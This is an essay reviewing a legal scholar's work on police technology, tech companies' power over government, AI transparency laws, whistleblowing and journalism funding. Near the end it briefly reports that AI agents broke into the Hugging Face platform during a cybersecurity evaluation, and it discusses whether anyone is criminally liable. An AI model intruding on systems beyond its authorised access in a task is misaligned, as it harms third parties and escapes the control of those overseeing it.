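Bloch-Wehba's article is subtitled "It's Not the Courts", which is surprising because it appeared three days after the Supreme Court had set a rule for police technology. She argues that the rule came late. The police in this case already had a warrant because Google required one, and Google had announced the end of central storage three years before the Court ruled. Her argument works for Google, but the ruling also has implications for companies that never adopted Google's policy and for similar techniques,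 such as demands for every phone that connected to a particular mast. It would be fairer to say that courts regulate police technology slowly and leave companies a great deal of power in the meantime.

### Company resistance and its limits

There is a serious argument that Google screened geofence warrants better than judges will. According to Lopez, Google objected that 3,000 warrants signed by judges were too broad, and police did not follow up on 2,500 of them. The figures do not include the police's reasons for giving up, but they suggest that many of the requests were not vital.

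Lopez attributes the difference to what each side has to consider. Google had to think about all its customers, most of whom had done nothing wrong. A judge usually rules on a search after it has produced evidence against the defendant, and may consider only that defendant's privacy. Finding the search unlawful could let a guilty person go free. Lopez expects that, over hundreds of cases, judges will narrow the right that the Supreme Court has just recognised.

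Bloch-Wehba accepts that platforms can be a powerful counterweight to the state, but she objects that nobody can count on them to be one. In 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that police were buying software to monitor social media, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram said they would cut off firms that sold such tools to police. Yet during the protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020, police still received alerts from Dataminr, a company with access to Twitter's full stream of posts. Twitter's terms barred its data customers from monitoring sensitive events, but Dataminr got around this by presenting itself as a breaking-news service. In the geofence case, too, Google was protecting its users from a danger that existed largely because it had kept their location histories.

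But democratic control might leave people with less privacy. Since the 1990s, Congress has required phone companies to build their networks so that police can tap them. In 2008, after newspapers exposed a secret wiretapping programme, it gave conditional legal immunity to the phone companies that had helped. In 2020, several senators proposed a law against encryption that police cannot get past even with a warrant. A legislature could also order Google to keep everyone's location history, which would be more democratic than what Google did in 2023. Bloch-Wehba does not propose this, but her distinction between privacy and democratic control implies that the public might have to accept such a law. In her article, she asks who ought to govern these practices but does not settle on an answer.

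Others think geofences are a good thing and worry that the law will restrict them too much. In *Geofence Warrants Are the Future (and That's a Good Thing)*, the law professor Jane Bambauer argues that they make police start from the facts of a crime, which leaves police less room to pick on someone they already suspect. The detective in Virginia had followed two false leads before he went to Google. A woman had accused her ex-boyfriend, and somebody else owned the same kind of car as the robber. Bambauer suspects that the ex-boyfriend and the car owner suffered more than the 18 people whose movements Google disclosed without names.

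Bambauer would limit geofences to small numbers of devices and perhaps to fairly serious crimes, and would require a judge's approval before police learn a name. She thinks requiring a full warrant at the start would be a mistake. She wrote after the trial judge's decision, and the Supreme Court has since held that this was a search, which she had doubted. Her fallback argument, that a brief and anonymous search can be reasonable without ordinary probable cause, is still open. But her comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of accounts that Google searched to find the 19, and Chatrie's main complaint was about those accounts.

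Bloch-Wehba agrees that geofences can solve crimes and that one helped catch Chatrie. She also mentions their possible use against immigrants, protesters and people seeking reproductive care. Limiting geofences to serious crimes might not fully prevent this, since legislatures decide what counts as serious.

### The case for legislation

The Policing Project at NYU, where Bloch-Wehba is an affiliated scholar, asked the Supreme Court in its *Amicus Brief in Chatrie v. United States* (2026) to treat geofencing as a search without allowing or banning all geofence warrants. It also asked the Court to rule in a way that would encourage lawmakers to act. On the day of the decision, the Policing Project (2026) said legislatures were best placed to decide when police may use such tools, what safeguards apply and how long data may be kept.

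Bloch-Wehba also wants public institutions to make these decisions, but she is much less hopeful that they will. She writes that Congress has repeatedly failed to pass privacy legislation and that only Utah has a law limiting police use of geofences and similar methods. The Policing Project is mainly trying to set limits on a useful tool, while Bloch-Wehba is more concerned with how companies came to set those limits.

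A law clinic at the University of Colorado has drafted a model state statute that offers one example of what public rules could look like. As Krishnamurthy explains, police could use a geofence only for the most serious crimes, and only after showing that ordinary methods had failed or probably would. They would first use a subpoena to find out how many devices were in the area, so that a judge could see how many people the search would affect. They would then have to show probable cause to get anonymous data, meet an intermediate standard to extend the period, and show probable cause again to get names. The state would publish annual figures on how often police used geofences and how many innocent people's data they collected.

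This would turn a stricter version of Google's procedure into law and apply it to every company. That matters because Krishnamurthy expects police to turn from Google to phone carriers, app developers and data brokers. Police can often buy data from brokers without a warrant, though a bill now before the Senate would narrow this gap. But the Colorado rules govern what police may demand. Companies would still decide what to store, so Google could have shut down the technique even if every state had adopted the rules by 2023.

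### Trade secrets in criminal cases

Companies can also control what a defendant learns after an arrest. In her interview with The Geek in Review, Bloch-Wehba discussed her paper "Rights, Knowledge, and Capture in the Datafied State", which covers privately developed tools that produce evidence for the police. Defendants have a right to challenge that evidence, but when they ask how a tool works, the vendor may claim that this is a trade secret. If the court accepts the claim, the defendant must contest a result without knowing how the software produced it.

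Bloch-Wehba says others wrote about this before her. In *Content Moderation as Surveillance* she cited research on Northpointe, which sells software that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. Judges use its scores in sentencing, but the company keeps the weight of each factor secret. She also gave the example of police forces that signed nondisclosure agreements with the Harris Corporation and concealed their use of its Stingray, a phone-tracking device.

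Her argument in the newer paper also concerns people who are not on trial. Police start using many of these tools before anyone has tested them properly. Defence lawyers have a strong reason to look for faults, and the public often learns from their findings whether a tool works. If a trade-secret claim stops the defence from looking, the next defendant and the police are no better informed. New York's DNA software fits this account well, because the criticisms of its code came from a defence expert.

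Vendors can reply that courts could let defence experts examine the code in confidence, as the New York judge did at first. Bloch-Wehba's objection to "atomized disclosure" in benefits cases applies here too, because such an order may give one defendant a fair chance, but other defendants and the public learn little from it.

Criminal trials are also a poor way to test software. Most American defendants plead guilty, and few of the rest can pay an expert to read code, so police could use a bad tool for years before anyone examined it. It would be better to test tools before the police buy them. An independent laboratory could run a tool on samples with known answers and publish the error rate, without requiring the vendor to reveal its code.

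## Technology companies inside government and the regulation of AI

Google could dictate terms for geofence searches because it had data that police could not get elsewhere. In "How Tech Took Over", Bloch-Wehba traces this kind of dependence to well before the internet. She told The Geek in Review that federal officials realised in the 1930s and 1940s that technology would be critical to economic progress and national security. They built institutions to support research, and the government then became a major customer for the results. Her examples are the National Science Foundation Act of 1950, which created an agency to fund basic science, and the military's spending on basic research.

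She does not think anyone planned the industry that resulted. The balance between economic and military aims shifted over the decades, and the industry's growth was neither predictable nor linear. She intends to turn the argument into a book but is writing it "one article at a time".

Other histories support the early part of her story. In the early 1960s ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded 70 percent of computer research in the United States, according to American Compass' *The indispensable and effective role of public policy*. The government also bought new products before they had a commercial market. The industry came to rely on this money. Its first major bust followed President Nixon's defence cuts in the early 1970s, according to History News Network's *Silicon Valley Was and Is The Child of the Military-Industrial Complex*.

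Bloch-Wehba thinks the more familiar account of how technology companies grew powerful fails to explain the present, when technology executives line up at a presidential inauguration and the federal government intervenes in a Mississippi lawsuit over permits for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On that account, the companies grew powerful because Washington chose to leave the internet largely alone when it became commercial in the mid-1990s. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, for example, has since 1996 protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

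The two accounts overlap, since the commercial internet grew out of networks that the government had paid for. But federal research money better explains why the United States has a large technology industry than why a few companies dominate it. Google and Facebook grew by selling advertising, long after the policies she describes began. AI Now Institute's *AI and Tech Industrial Policy* adds an extremely permissive antitrust policy to the list of government favours, which helps explain the dominance of a few companies.

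Others give more credit to private investors. Reason's *How Venture Capital Made the Future* describes how the financier Arthur Rock helped eight engineers leave their employer in 1957 and start Fairchild Semiconductor. But Fairchild sold many of its early chips for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, so the example is less of a problem for Bloch-Wehba than it seems. *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025) poses a more serious challenge. It traces the industry's power partly to a few extremely wealthy men and the forms of corporate governance that keep them in charge. If that is right, a history of federal science policy leaves out much of what makes today's companies so hard to control.

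### Cloud services and the state action doctrine

Under the state action doctrine, the US Constitution binds the government and not private parties, with limited exceptions. A company may count as part of the government if it does a job that traditionally only the government has done, or if officials force or closely direct its conduct. In 1946, for example, the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a company that owned an entire town.

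Bloch-Wehba thinks the doctrine works better for traditional contractors, such as a private doctor whom a state hires to treat prisoners, than for companies that provide "the thing that makes the government run". A handful of companies supply much of the cloud infrastructure that federal agencies use to store records and run software. A court that asks whether providing it is a traditional government function has little to compare it with, because nothing much like it existed 20 or 30 years ago. The public also has little reason to notice whether an agency's data sits with Google, Oracle or the agency itself. She calls the result a hybrid form of governance and says scholars are still "feeling around in the dark" for principles to apply to it.

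An agency must still obey the Constitution no matter who runs its computers. The West Virginia Medicaid recipients won their case even though a contractor had applied the algorithm. The doctrine leaves out only the company's own decisions, such as how long it keeps data or how difficult it makes switching providers. Treating the company as the government would be a clumsy remedy, since the same cloud provider may also serve newspapers and shops.

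Bloch-Wehba worries most about how hard it is for agencies to leave a vendor. She imagines the Department of the Interior signing a long contract with Google for cloud services. A new administration might dislike the deal but would probably keep it, because moving the department's information to another vendor would cost too much. Few people even bother to switch from Gmail to Outlook. The Nation (2025) likewise accuses the big cloud companies of opaque pricing and of making it needlessly difficult to change providers.

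But the government can drop a technology company. In March 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company barred the use of its AI model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Kris, *Non-State Entities and National Security*, 2026). The government also cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). An AI model is probably easier to replace than a system holding years of an agency's records, so this does not refute Bloch-Wehba's point about the cloud, but it does suggest that the title "How Tech Took Over" is too one-sided. The Benton Institute's *Trump's Tech Governance* argues that many large companies now give way to the government because it can decide which of them prosper.

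When Bloch-Wehba presented an early version of the paper in Berlin in 2022, her audience was baffled and told her that Europe did not have this problem. She offers two reasons: European governments provide more services themselves, and most European constitutional democracies have no equally strong state action doctrine. The United States could also build its own systems, or demand some control in return for public investment, but historically it has done neither. European governments also depend on American technology companies, despite their different constitutional doctrines, and many are now trying to reduce that dependence.

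### "Information Law Pluralism"

Legislatures can impose duties on companies that the Constitution does not reach. A couple of years before the interview, Bloch-Wehba set out to read every proposed or enacted state bill on AI, which she now calls "a stupid project". She found that the bills varied a great deal but had the common aim of making AI providers generate information about their products and share it with somebody.

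In *Information Law Pluralism*, Bloch-Wehba (2025) uses "information law" to mean the legal structures that govern how knowledge is produced, validated and shared. The term covers subjects that lawyers usually treat separately, such as privacy and public disclosure. She borrows from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues that whether it is right to pass on information depends on the setting. For example, it may be right to share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Bloch-Wehba applies this idea to the duties lawmakers place on technology companies.

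The right tool therefore depends on who needs to know. Someone applying for a job through an AI interviewing system needs to hear about it directly. Utah's law requires people who use generative AI in certain sensitive conversations to disclose it if asked. The wider public needs to know roughly how systems work in practice. Researchers often need access to internal data, because they can find patterns that no single user would see. Regulators need reports from the companies they oversee, such as impact assessments that describe the harms a system might cause and what the company has done about them.

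When The Geek in Review asked which tool was most promising, Bloch-Wehba declined to choose. Each tool has limits on its own. A job applicant can learn from a notice that software will score her interview, but not whether it marks down people with her accent. A researcher with enough data might discover that it does, but cannot order the company to stop. A regulator can, but it may never learn of the problem if it has only the company's own impact assessment. With an independent audit, it could check that assessment.

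This is a change of emphasis from "Access to Algorithms", where she objected to deals that let one affected person see a system's workings in confidence. She now sees a role for non-public disclosure, as long as the public gets useful information by other means. That could make trade secrets easier to handle, because a company has less to fear from showing its data to a regulator than from posting it online.

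She also hopes that information law can build "countervailing power" against the technology industry. That will depend on whether regulators and researchers have the money and authority to use the information they receive. Her description of state laws may already be out of date. By March 2026, 13 states had passed 14 measures in that year's sessions, according to the Free State Foundation (2026). One of them, Vermont's rule that AI videos of political candidates carry a label, fits her account. But Indiana and New York restricted uses of AI whether or not they are disclosed. Indiana limited when health insurers may use AI, and a New York measure bars state and local government from using it to displace workers.

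### Whistleblowers

Audits and assessments can miss what a company's own staff know. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to Congress, the *Wall Street Journal* and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?*, Bloch-Wehba (2023) argued that such leaks are a central source of information about the industry because technology companies rely heavily on trade secrecy, nondisclosure agreements and surveillance of their workers.

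The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers, so workers have to find one that covers their case. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation if they report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and they may also get a large reward. An engineer worried about a dangerous product can use this law if the company has misled investors about the danger. Labour law protects workers who act together to improve their conditions, and a growing number of fired organisers have used it successfully. But Christopher Wylie broke a nondisclosure agreement when he told the *Guardian* how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data in political campaigns, and no statute would have protected him if the company had sued.

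This patchwork of legal protections also affects what the public learns. If the law protects workers who report fraud but not those who report data breaches, the public will probably hear more about fraud. Workers who cannot afford to lose a job or fight a lawsuit are more likely to stay silent. Bloch-Wehba also worries that Congress will react to one scandal after another and neglect broader problems, such as the lack of a comprehensive privacy law.

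In *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, Bloch-Wehba (2024) proposes adding whistleblower protections to technology transparency laws and to the statute governing the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal regulator of new technology. The commission lacks the resources to check systematically whether companies obey its orders. She suggests that expert agencies could also run hotlines. She presents these protections as one necessary part of regulation, since individual leaks cannot replace systematic disclosure.

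In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at what motivates whistleblowers and how the whole reporting process works, to help policymakers design a whistleblower programme for AI. Companies can fairly object that leaks may expose users' private data or legitimate business secrets. That is a good argument for hotlines, because a worried employee with no trusted official to call may go straight to a newspaper.

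### The campaign against state AI laws

Bloch-Wehba had expected the states to experiment with different ways of regulating AI. This seemed likely after the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal funding.

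In August 2026 she said that the threatened suits had not yet been filed. By then, however, the Justice Department had joined a suit brought by xAI. The company sued on 9 April to block Colorado's SB24-205, which was due to take effect on 30 June, and the department intervened on 24 April, according to In-House Counsel Tracker's *AI State Legislation*. The law covered AI systems used in decisions such as hiring, lending and admissions. It required companies that made or used them to assess their impact, make disclosures and reduce the risk of discrimination. Bloch-Wehba says Colorado has since substantially weakened the law, partly in response to these threats.

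xAI has also sued California over its AI transparency rules. One such rule, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, as Kiowa County Press' *How states are placing guardrails around AI* explains. Bloch-Wehba calls the company's litigation "pretty successful", and Colorado is her best evidence. It also shows that a lawsuit can change a law before any court strikes it down.

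The companies have a serious First Amendment argument against disclosure rules, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Courts usually allow rules that require plain facts about a product, but they are more suspicious when a company has to address a contested subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. AI companies could make the same argument against impact assessments, which may require them to say whether their own products discriminate. A list of training data is closer to plain fact, but disclosing it may reveal trade secrets.

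Critics also say that state laws will be expensive to follow and may contradict one another. beSpacific's *The Growing Risks of Fragmented State AI Laws* warns of overlapping or conflicting audit and transparency rules whose effects extend beyond the states that pass them. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* expects the patchwork to burden some organisations more than others. Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* finds that only 33 of the 276 state laws it analysed regulate AI developers or deployers specifically, and that only 12 states have passed such laws. This suggests that the problem is smaller than critics claim, but a company that sells one product nationwide may still have to redesign it for a single large state. Using several tools at once, as Bloch-Wehba prefers, would add to the cost, especially for small companies.

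The national security argument is that the United States is in a race with China and must not slow its companies down. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that "not losing to China" should become the top mission of federal research funding. It says American decline is inevitable without major policy changes. It lists cuts to government research and a shortage of technical skills among the country's weaknesses, so its remedy looks more like the federal support of the 1940s than deregulation.

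Bloch-Wehba replies that China does regulate AI. In April 2026, for example, PYMNTS's *TechReg Blog* (2026) featured an analysis of draft Chinese rules for AI-generated "digital virtual humans". She adds that nobody would have cited national security as a reason to leave nuclear weapons unregulated, and doubts anyone can win an arms race.

These replies work against people who want no rules at all, but are weaker against people who want a single set of federal rules. The nuclear comparison may even support the case for federal rules, because federal law largely prevents American states from setting their own safety rules for nuclear power. The better argument for state laws is that Congress has not passed a national standard to replace them.

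Bloch-Wehba is also concerned about companies whose product tests may break existing laws. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. When an interviewer said this would be a crime if an individual had done it, she answered, "Absolutely." She thinks companies are not "held to account the way that an individual might be".

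Part of the difference may come from the law's focus on intent. The main federal hacking statute generally punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and prosecutors may struggle to prove that intent when a company's test went further than it intended. An individual whose software escaped by accident could raise the same defence. There are other ways to hold a company responsible, such as a civil suit for negligence, which does not require proof of intent.

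### A national journalism foundation

Much of what the public knows about these companies comes from journalists, whose employers have lost readers and advertising to the same companies. Several governments have tried to make platforms pay news organisations. Bloch-Wehba, who used to represent journalists, opposes this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rethinking Federal Support for Journalism*. When Canada required platforms to bargain with publishers, Meta blocked news links instead. In Australia, platforms made deals, but the terms are secret and large publishers seem to have benefited most. Publishers also might not spend the money on reporting. Hedge funds own half of American newspapers, and some well-funded papers have cut their newsrooms anyway. She also thinks a newspaper that depends on Google's money is no more independent than one that depends on the government's.

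She would prefer a National Journalism Foundation modelled on the National Science Foundation (NSF). Scientists once feared that federal money would bring federal control of their research, and the NSF addressed this by having independent experts review proposals. A journalism foundation could also use peer review, along with published criteria for what serves the public interest. She would put places with little local news first.

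That priority may be hard to combine with the scientific model. When Congress created the science foundation, people disagreed about whether to spread money across the country or give it to the best researchers, and the second approach mostly won, according to AEI's *Metascience, R&D, and Federal Research Spending*. Reviewers who look only for the best journalism might send most of the money to cities that already have strong newspapers. The foundation would probably need to reserve funds for neglected areas and judge applicants there against one another.

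The main objection is that politicians will use the money to control the press. Kennedy, a media commentator, points out that direct government funding allows interference, and that even with good safeguards the government can take the money away. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Let's shore up funding for local news* calls for governments to help news outlets raise revenue without gaining influence over them. Bloch-Wehba takes this danger seriously, and says the National Science Foundation and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting became "political footballs" because Congress sets their budgets. The Corporation, which distributed federal money to public radio and television, no longer exists.

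She would give the foundation its own source of income. Early planners of public broadcasting considered a tax on television sets, and she suggests that a tax on AI could serve the same purpose today. The Objective's *Media policy* (2025) also favours a dedicated tax, and cites New Jersey's grant-making consortium as an example of how some states already fund local news. Under such a tax, AI companies would pay for journalism but, unlike Google in a private deal, could not choose which newsrooms got the money or threaten to withdraw it from one that annoyed them.

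Congress could still repeal the tax or spend the proceeds on something else. Peer review does not fully protect grants either, since in 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand that had passed it. A newspaper could lose its funding the same way halfway through an investigation, so a journalism foundation would need to pay its grants in advance or make them very hard to revoke.
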